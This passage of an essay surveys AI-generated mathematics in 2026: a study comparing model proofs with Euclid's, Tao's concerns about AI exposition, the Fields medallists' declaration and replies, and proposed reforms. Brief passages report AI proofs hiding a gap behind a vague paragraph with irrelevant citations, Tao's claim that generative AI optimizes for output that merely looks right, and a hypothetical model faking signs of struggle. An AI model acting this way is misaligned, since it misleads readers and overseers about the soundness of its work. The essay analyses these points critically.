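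Their example is Proposition 18 of Book V, whose two proofs share no citations. The proposition says that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. For instance, 6 is to 4 as 9 is to 6, so 10 is to 4 as 15 is to 6. Euclid argues by contradiction. If the second proportion were false, some magnitude other than *d* would have to complete it, and three earlier propositions rule that out.

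The model went back to Euclid's definition of equal ratios. By this definition, *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d* if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, comparing *m* copies of *a* with *n* copies of *b* gives the same result (larger, equal or smaller) as comparing *m* copies of *c* with *n* copies of *d*. A direct proof from this definition is short. Since *m* copies of *a* + *b* include *m* copies of *b*, comparing them with *n* copies of *b* amounts to comparing *m* copies of *a* with *n* − *m* copies of *b*. If *n* is no larger than *m*, the *m* copies of *a* + *b* are always larger. The same holds for *c* and *d*, and since *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, the comparisons agree.

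I don't think Euclid's proof is the better one. It assumes that a magnitude completing the proportion exists, which Euclid had not proved, and commentators have long objected to this. The direct proof doesn't need that assumption, and it shows why the proportion still holds after *b* and *d* are added. A proof built from the ground up may be longer without being harder to understand.

### How much of the difference is style

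Part of the difference probably arises because the agents had to list everything they used, whereas Heath leaves many postulates and common notions implicit. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same line of argument as Euclid's and differed only in how finely they cited their sources. Citation practice cannot explain all of the difference, though, because the models' citations still went further back when Li and colleagues counted only citations to propositions.

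The main comparison is also between two runs of Opus, which share the same training, so we should expect them to resemble each other more than they resemble a Greek text from about 300 BC. Different models also agreed with each other more than with Euclid overall. But Euclid is the only human prover in the study, so it can't measure how much two mathematicians would differ on the same propositions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they need more human proofs and that their results may not extend to modern mathematics or to formal proofs.

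The models also differed from one another. Fable 5.1 took a different route from Euclid's on only 34 propositions (7%), and Astra on 161 (35%). Opus did so on about 27%, and more often when Euclid's proof was long. An AI judge sorted the proofs into these categories, and two experts confirmed a sample of 18 of the different routes, though they considered four borderline. Experts also confirmed 26 errors in the 1,395 Opus proofs. The judge found none in the proofs by the two newer models.

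Li and colleagues connect their result to earlier findings that AI proofs are verbose, keep returning to local details, and favour procedures and algebra over geometric or structural insight. Two of the papers they cite for verbosity are about AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which write in formal languages, where human proofs are long too. Li and colleagues' own word counts are better evidence about language models. Euclid's proofs average 314 words in Heath's translation, Opus's 568 and Fable's 702. Astra's average only 375, so AI proofs need not be verbose.

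They plausibly suggest that building from the ground up may explain the other traits too, since a proof that avoids established results needs more small steps. The experts who read some of the proofs judged whether they were valid and how they differed from Euclid's, but not how readable they were, so the study cannot show that the models' habits make proofs harder to follow.

### Friction

Tao complains that AI writing often dwells on trivialities while it passes briefly through the most novel parts, or even obscures them. The Euclid study supports the point about trivialities, since the models spelled out more of the basic material, but it cannot test the point about novel parts because nothing in the *Elements* is new. First Proof can test both. On Problem 8, ChatGPT wrote at length about easy material and then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph with irrelevant citations.

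The hurried passage in that solution hid a gap, but Tao is also concerned about correct proofs. When a person writes up a proof, the parts they found difficult usually show signs of it, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph obviously rewritten several times. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks readers learn from it because it shows them where to slow down. He reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes as a young man. By struggling through such papers, Tao came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out.

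Tao is an unusual reader, and people who gave up on Bourgain's papers might remember the friction less fondly. But he distinguishes natural friction from the artificial kind, such as typing errors and disorganization, and worries that AI polish removes both. The referees for First Proof found something worse, AI proofs that slowed the reader down where the mathematics wasn't difficult. The UCLA system's solution to Problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and its solution to Problem 9 had two names for the same quantity.

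Tao is probably right that AI exposition will improve. ProofCouncil improved on Astra's citations in October by adding a harness around the same model, and companies could train models on referees' judgments of exposition as well as on correctness. Natural friction is harder to achieve, because a model would have to report honestly where it had struggled. A model that just added apologetic remarks where difficulty seemed likely would mislead the reader.

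### Testing for good questions

Neither experiment tested whether AI can pose a worthwhile conjecture or build a theory. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems, but they wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposals for measuring this ability. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, lists generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for future work.

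One reason is that referees can usually tell within a few days whether a proof is right, but it may take decades to learn whether a conjecture is valuable. Even a false conjecture can be valuable, as Poincaré's claim about the sphere was. A panel of experts could rate new conjectures immediately, but only on how promising they looked.

Researchers could instead train a model only on work published before a discovery, give it the data available at the time, and see whether it picked out the question that turned out to matter. Murmurations would make a good case, because the averages that reveal them are simple to compute and specialists had the data for decades without looking at these averages. The test would still be limited to questions that people already value, so a model that posed a better one would get no credit.

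## The Fields medallists' declaration and the replies to it

While some mathematicians tested the quality of AI proofs, others asked whether many more of them would be good for the subject. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration. Tao (2026) posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explained that it came from a week of discussions, because the group thought the matter too urgent for a longer consultation. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed it, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

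The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving a famous problem used to mean finding new ideas, and that other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. In their view, solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. AI companies treat it as a benchmark, and the signatories warn that by mass-producing true-or-false answers, these companies could "destroy fertile ground" where new ideas might have grown.

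The signatories call students and ideas the most precious resources of their profession. Supervisors often choose a problem because working on it will develop a student's skills. Ideas spread through talks, conversations and careful writing, all of which take time. A rushed announcement leaves no time to work out what is new in a proof or to credit the people whose work it uses. They add that even a good idea from an AI system would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to develop it.

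The medallists slightly overstate the history when they call the solution of a famous problem "a certain sign" of new insight. Solving and understanding usually went together, but the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem used mostly older ideas and left people looking for a reason why the theorem is true. Their worry remains, because if people could solve a problem without understanding it, this can presumably happen more often when AI does the solving.

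The signatories don't oppose AI in mathematics. They say it could speed up genuine understanding, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Two days before the declaration, Tao wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly. In the same week, other mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning since before the Navier–Stokes result.

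### Goals that used to move together

Tao had given the reasoning behind the declaration in his August essay. He listed mathematicians' goals, including solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and creating works of lasting beauty. In the past, progress towards one goal usually brought progress towards the others. Someone who solved a hard problem might invent a technique, others would take it up, and their students would write the textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore talk about one or two goals and leave the rest unstated.

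Tao expects this to change because of Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remarks on monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording Tao quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure is useful because it tends to rise with something harder to observe. People who try to raise the measure directly will find ways to do so without changing the other thing.

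For example, AI systems settled Erdős problems 728, 729 and 401 with essentially one argument, so counting solved problems would show three times as much progress as counting ideas.

Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to trigger Goodhart's law. First, he says, generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory rather than output that has the intended property, so it is good at finding output that looks right but isn't. Second, investors reward achievements that a company can demonstrate and quote, and solved problems are ideal for this.

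The technical reason is weaker than it was, because a model that has to satisfy Lean can no longer get a false proof accepted. But Lean checks only correctness, so training a model on Lean's results does not bring people any closer to understanding its proofs.

Tao also points out that mathematicians had trouble absorbing new work before AI. The literature was growing, major proofs were getting longer, and journals struggled to find referees. He expects AI to make all this much worse by moving the subject from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Journals, prizes, hiring rules and the custom of crediting whoever proves a theorem first all date from a time when proofs were hard to produce.

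Tao also worries about the supply of good problems. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he says that companies are mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop. This gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. Bloom's list exists because Erdős openly shared the questions he wanted answered.

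### The theorem economy

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, had explained in *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026) why the profession was so exposed to AI. He describes an unwritten honour code under which mathematicians say in private that definitions, explanations and teaching matter enormously, but give jobs and prestige to those who prove the hardest theorems. G. H. Hardy expressed this attitude bluntly when he called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

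The code limited favouritism, because theorems are easier to judge than insight. It also tended to reward the right people, because a hard theorem usually required a new concept. Bessis compares solving a big conjecture to a cryptographic proof, since it gives evidence that the solver had the idea, and that evidence is easy to check and very hard to fake.

He uses his own career to show what the code leaves out. His best-known result settled a classical conjecture about certain groups of symmetries. The main ingredient was a definition from another paper of his that he never submitted to a journal. Finding the right definitions was hard, and the theorems then followed almost by themselves. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

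AI breaks the link because it can supply the theorem without the concept, or at least without one that anyone can use. Bessis's example is the formalization in Lean of Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. A group had spent years on it when, early in 2026, the company Math Inc. finished the job with AI. The resulting 200,000 lines contain no clear definitions or results for other users to build on. The group could still have done the slower work of making the code fit for Mathlib, but it could no longer get the credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proof, warned that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland".

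Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a readable layer, such as Mathlib, and "Mathslop", his name for a layer of results that are certainly true but that nobody has understood. He concedes that Mathslop would have some value.

He also suggests that many AI solutions come from what he calls the Overhang, the unclaimed results that would follow from connections nobody has noticed. He thinks much of mathematics consists of such connections, and he found one himself when one of his most original constructions turned out to be essentially the same as an existing one in a distant subject. A mathematician reads a few hundred of the millions of published papers in a career, while a model can train on nearly all of them. The unit distance proof fits this description well, since most of its parts were already in print.

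Human mathematicians who use up part of the Overhang usually also add to it by posing new problems and introducing new concepts. If models only took from it, Tao's comparison with mining would be exact. The record so far is mixed. The unit distance proof and the non-sofic group quickly led to new theorems, but only after specialists took them up, and OpenAI published hundreds of results at once in October.

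Bessis ended with a "nuclear scenario" in which an AI lab, a year later, spends a few billion dollars to produce a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said he didn't expect it to happen exactly like that. Seven months later the proof arrived, with 17 million lines. Bessis advised mathematicians to explain in advance what they value, because "when you look like a sore loser, nobody cares what you say". The medallists published their declaration ten weeks before the Riemann proof. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) had made nearly the same case in August, calling theorems the residue of mathematical work and understanding its product.

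### Who pays the debt

Four days after the declaration, Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, wrote *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) for Tao's blog. When code works but was written quickly and untidily, everyone who builds on it later has to spend time untangling it. Programmers call this technical debt, and Cohn applies the phrase to AI proofs.

He explains that people publish lists of open problems to invite others into a subject and suggest what might be fruitful, not to admit defeat or ask for help. A mathematician who accepts the invitation benefits from that guidance, and in return helps everyone else understand the solution and poses further problems. Cohn had tried for many years to solve the problem for which Viazovska won her medal. He would have liked to solve it first, but her solution opened lines of work that he could join, so he counts it as a gain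 for everyone, including himself.

AI solutions often break this bargain. Cohn describes them as cryptic and poorly motivated, with needless complications, even when they contain important new ideas. Reading one carefully can be exceptionally unpleasant, and the people who do it get less credit than whoever announced the solution, although they may understand it better. He compares such solutions to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. Even if that proof is correct, it has had little of the hoped-for impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it.

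Lei and Ren's simplified proof for Navier–Stokes shows that people can supply the understanding a proof lacks, and quite fast. But few results are famous enough to attract that kind of work. Most of the 372 in OpenAI's October release will have to wait until someone volunteers to do it.

Cohn also makes the stronger claim that nobody can separate the useful answers from the understanding. He argues that people without the relevant understanding cannot work out which question to ask, so a service that only returned answers would often answer the wrong one. This is convincing as an account of applied mathematics, but it doesn't show that an unexplained answer to a well-chosen question is useless. Miller's test for primes became certain in November without anyone having to understand the new proof, though somebody had needed to understand the generalized Riemann hypothesis well enough to see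 that the test required it.

### Three disputes

The replies to the declaration mix three separate disputes: what mathematics is for, whether AI systems lack insight now, and whether they will continue to lack it. A person's view on one doesn't determine their view on the others. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who signed the declaration, had said in July that he was on the optimistic side and expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Jacob Tsimerman, who did not sign, expects AI to overtake mathematicians. Both won Fields Medals that week.

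### What mathematics is for

Gowers also declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he begins with something he agrees with. At about the age of 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wanted to show that the difference between two neighbouring cubes is never itself a cube, so he wrote out the differences, then the differences between those, and so on:

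```
1     8     27     64     125
   7     19     37     61
     12     18     24
         6      6
```

The third row goes up in equal steps, so the fourth is constant. He found that *n*th powers always end in a row of *n*!, which is 6 for cubes. This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when teachers later taught him difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. He tells the story to illustrate the medallists' point that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it.

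Gowers disagrees about the purpose of mathematics. For a quarter of a century, since his essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", he has held that mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who value understanding mainly as a way to solve problems to those who value problems mainly as a way to gain understanding. Vukutu's *The cultures of mathematics education* reports that he gave Erdős as an example of a problem solver and Michael Atiyah as an example of a theory builder. MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, reproduces a passage in which Gowers wrote that mathematics obviously "needs both sorts of mathematicians". He also thought the profession favoured the theory builders.

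When 25 of the most honoured mathematicians called problem solving only a tool, he took them to be telling a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. But he was anxious not to start an opposing camp. He agrees that there is a crisis, and had already warned that the literature might expand vastly with no community of experts who understood it. He also discloses that OpenAI gives him free and early access to models but has never paid him, and that the success of language models has removed one of the main reasons for his own research on how people find proofs.

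The signatories could reply that they were describing what mathematics gives to the world, which doesn't depend on what motivates any one mathematician. A doctor may enjoy diagnosis for its own sake, while medicine exists to make people well. Gowers sees this, and suspects that most of the signatories care about collective understanding. His objection is still a good one against their wording, since they call understanding "the primary goal" without distinguishing one person's goal from the profession's.

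Gowers says his attitude is very close to Tsimerman's. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman says that truth and beauty are there when you step back from mathematics, but that close up "you just want to win". In May he had written on X that many people enjoy mathematics mainly as problem solving. If that disappeared, he said, the loss would not be trivial, and many of them might not want to go on.

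Tsimerman was replying to Litt, who thinks much more would be left. Litt asks his readers to imagine a library containing a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any answer. A mathematician there would be "unbelievably excited". They would ask about the Riemann hypothesis, then about their own favourite conjecture, and would work until they understood the answers. On this view, mathematicians would still have their real job to do even if machines solved everything.

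They disagree less than it seems, because each describes a different kind of mathematician. A theory builder would be happy in the library, while a problem solver might feel like a climber dropped on the summit by helicopter. Litt's thought experiment also depends heavily on the library's guides. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis came without one, and in the week after its release even number theorists couldn't use it to learn why the theorem is true.

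Gowers's childhood story also bears on what students would lose. He attempted the case of cubes without knowing that Leonhard Euler had settled it over 200 years earlier, and he learned just as much as if it had been unsolved. People can therefore still train on solved problems, as they do with textbook exercises. AI takes away the chance to be first, and with it the usual way of turning that training into a career. This harms young mathematicians in particular, but it is a different harm from the loss of understanding, and changing how universities hire would do more to address it than better explanations would.

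Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with the signatories that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks their objections "will not age well". In his reply for Proofs and Prompts, he argues that understanding has always been selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. He argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, has also changed with the tools, from geometric construction to symbols to computer-assisted proof, and that building on machine-checked theorems would be another such change.

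Nguyen is right that nobody understands everything they use. But a mathematician who cites the classification relies on many people who each understand some part of it, while for a time there may be nobody who understands any part of an AI proof. Nguyen also says that nobody misses the old skill of finding longitude at sea now that satellites do it. But sailors only wanted to know where they were, so satellites could fully replace the skill. The comparison doesn't apply to someone who wants to know why a theorem is true, rather than just to use it.

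### Whether AI lacks insight now

Sergiu Klainerman, who studies the mathematics of black holes, argues that solving famous problems doesn't show that AI can invent concepts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) illustrates the difference with Niels Henrik Abel's and Évariste Galois's work on polynomial equations. Formulas built from arithmetic and roots solve all equations of degree two, three and four. Abel proved that no such formula covers all equations of degree five, and Galois then explained why. The solutions of an equation have a group of symmetries, and the structure of that group determines whether the solutions can be written using arithmetic and roots. The solutions of *x*⁵ = 2 can be written this way, but those of *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0 can't. Klainerman says that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's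 theory transformed algebra.

The example illustrates his point well, but it also weakens the case for alarm. Abel's answer did not deter Galois, who found the better explanation within about a decade. People also produce opaque first proofs, as Abel did. Klainerman and his colleagues' own proof that certain black holes are stable fills well over two thousand pages.

He suggests that models might lack the gift because they learn from finished texts, which leave out how somebody first had the idea. Gowers had made a similar suggestion in August about published proofs, which leave out the false starts. Klainerman also asks what objective could lead a machine to discover calculus or evolution, since present systems improve by pursuing objectives that people supply.

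The cases give him partial support. In September, Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, listed intuition, theory building and the choice of questions among the things models still struggled with, and no AI system has yet produced anything like Galois theory. But it is no longer plausible that models only calculate or look things up. Fournier-Facio considered the model's criterion for non-sofic groups the key novelty of that proof. The walk that solved Problem 1196 cleared up a subject that a specialist had been making steadily more complicated. These ideas are smaller in scale than a theory, but most mathematicians would be glad to have had one of them.

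In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Nestor Guillen (2026) questions whether such ideas belong to the machine at all. He follows the social scientist Henry Farrell and his co-authors, who argue that a large model is a cultural technology that lets people use what others have accumulated, rather than an intelligent agent. If so, an original idea in a model's output comes from the shared culture of mathematics, and mathematicians should take communal pride in it. Guillen separates the technology from the companies that sell it, and imagines communities developing their own uses of it, perhaps starting from models that anyone can download.

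Guillen had written most of his essay before September, and felt that the Navier–Stokes episode supported it because Buckmaster gave so much credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But that is evidence about one human-led project. OpenAI's summary of earlier work mentioned neither of them, and it is difficult to be proud of a contribution that nobody can trace. Guillen's account also doesn't settle whether a model had a new idea, since human mathematicians get their ideas from the same culture. Its practical value is that it makes attribution matter more, because naming the people behind the output would make it a shared achievement.

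### Whether it will go on lacking it

In July Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that he expected AI to overtake mathematicians at their own work "within two years". Acting on that belief, he has stopped taking graduate students, because they might be preparing for a career that won't exist, and he announced in the week of his Fields Medal that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Klainerman reports that Tsimerman, in his lecture at the same congress, also expected AI to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years.

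His main argument is that earlier predictions of this kind were wrong. People said that a machine that could speak would never do mathematics, and then that one that could win school competitions would never do research. He thinks the claim that AI will never build theories will fail in the same way. Litt's change of mind supports him. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt on a bet he made in March 2025 that AI would not be able, by 2030, to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 without human help and at a similar cost. He gave odds of three to one, which would be fair if AI had a one-in-four chance of succeeding. Litt has a reputation for resisting hype, and by February 2026 he expected to lose the bet.

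Klainerman calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, particularly because they demoralise young mathematicians. That harm is serious if the predictions are wrong, but it isn't a reason to think they are wrong, and a student choosing a career would want to hear a forecast that might be right. Tsimerman's move to OpenAI is some reason for caution, though his forecast is about work he loves and he gains little if it comes true.

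Deng expects people to supply theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details, and when AI improves, "we'll redefine what are technical details". His optimism relies on an older pattern, which Ellenberg described in 2014 when he wrote that mathematicians stay just ahead of the computers and reclassify whatever they lose as computation. The pattern has held since the first calculators, but it depends on there always being something left to move on to, and Tsimerman denies that there always will be.

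Past trends do not show which of them is right. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI complains that mathematicians often judge AI by what it can do now and ignore how fast it is changing. But he told Understanding AI in the summer that the evidence was consistent both with AI reaching a ceiling before it can develop truly new theories and with it going on to develop them. The November proofs have since made a low ceiling much less likely, but they do not show that there is no ceiling.

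Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at helping people understand them. First Proof's results from October suggest that the two skills improve at different speeds, since ProofCouncil's solutions were nearly all correct but often badly explained. The lag may not be permanent, though, and much of Cohn's complaint would disappear if models learned to write well.

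Part of the declaration's argument would hold even if AI proofs came with perfect explanations. Cohn argues that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively, however good the teacher or the book. If he is right, people would still need problems to struggle with, time to do it and a reason to bother. The signatories would have a stronger case if they had relied more on this point and less on the present faults of AI proofs, which companies may well correct.

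### What to change

The declaration left Doğan "completely dissatisfied", although he agrees that mathematics is about understanding. He finds it naive to complain that companies' aims differ from those of mathematicians, since companies have commercial aims. Universities judge young researchers by their lists of publications, and he thinks it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Twenty-five Fields medallists could have demanded a change in those rewards, but they did not.

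This criticism of the text is fair. The signatories write that the profession must adapt "in several ways" but name none of them. Some had been more specific elsewhere. In August Tao had asked mathematicians to give less weight to generating proofs, and especially to being first, and more to exposition, refereeing and getting results into textbooks. That change is difficult for the reason Bessis identified. Hiring committees rely on theorems because they are easy to compare, and nobody has found an equally objective way to compare explanations.

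Tao also proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it that is correct and properly attributed. This rule would have stopped few of the results that mathematicians value. The group that simplified the unit distance proof would easily have met it, as would Lei and Ren with their version of the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge would not have met it for the Riemann hypothesis in November, since he said he had little mastery of part of the argument.

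The rule is sensible for journals, because their readers want to learn the proof. If it had applied to every kind of release, it would have held back the Lean code that let volunteers start simplifying the Riemann proof, and certainty about hundreds of theorems that assumed the hypothesis. The rule also puts the burden on the authors, although other people may be the first to understand an AI proof. Thorne, for example, could lecture on the Riemann proof in December without having helped find it.

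Tao would let journals use AI to screen out submissions with missing references, inadequate checking or incoherent writing, but he doesn't think it can replace human referees. He would tightly restrict AI in the training of young mathematicians, since a student who hands in correct homework hasn't necessarily learned anything. He also wants venues for negative and partial results, which would help correct the habit of announcing only successes.

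Many of these ideas build on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which a working group published in June after a conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Unlike the medallists, the group made detailed recommendations, 23 in all. One is that authors should disclose the tools they use. Tao did so in his essay, stating that AI had helped him search the literature, make the diagrams and turn his slides into prose. The group also recommended that human authors take responsibility for correctness and citations, that only humans receive credit, and that authors who cannot trace the sources of an AI system's ideas say so in the paper.

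Two recommendations to mathematical organisations bear most directly on understanding. The first is to consider requiring a human description of the central arguments whenever automated tools have produced a result. The second is to insist on peer-reviewed publication, so that a press release or blog post can support a paper but not replace it. OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes manuscript might have met part of the first requirement, because its opening pages describe the mechanism in physical terms. The original Riemann release, with code and a four-page announcement, fell far short of it.

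The working group acknowledged that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but none in the decisions of companies. A journal can refuse a paper that breaks the rules, which matters a great deal to a postdoctoral researcher but hardly at all to a company that publishes on its own website. The group therefore also called for research laboratories independent of industry and asked publishers not to let anyone train models on an author's work without consent.

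More proposals followed in the autumn. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026) reports on an October meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, with working groups on open-source tools, research evaluation and collaboration with AI companies. Klainerman proposes an academic consortium that would give researchers powerful AI tools with enforceable guarantees that nobody else could use their unpublished ideas. That would address the suspicion Thom raised after discussing his work with ChatGPT, but it would not stop a company from setting thousands of agents to work on a problem because of a rumour, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.
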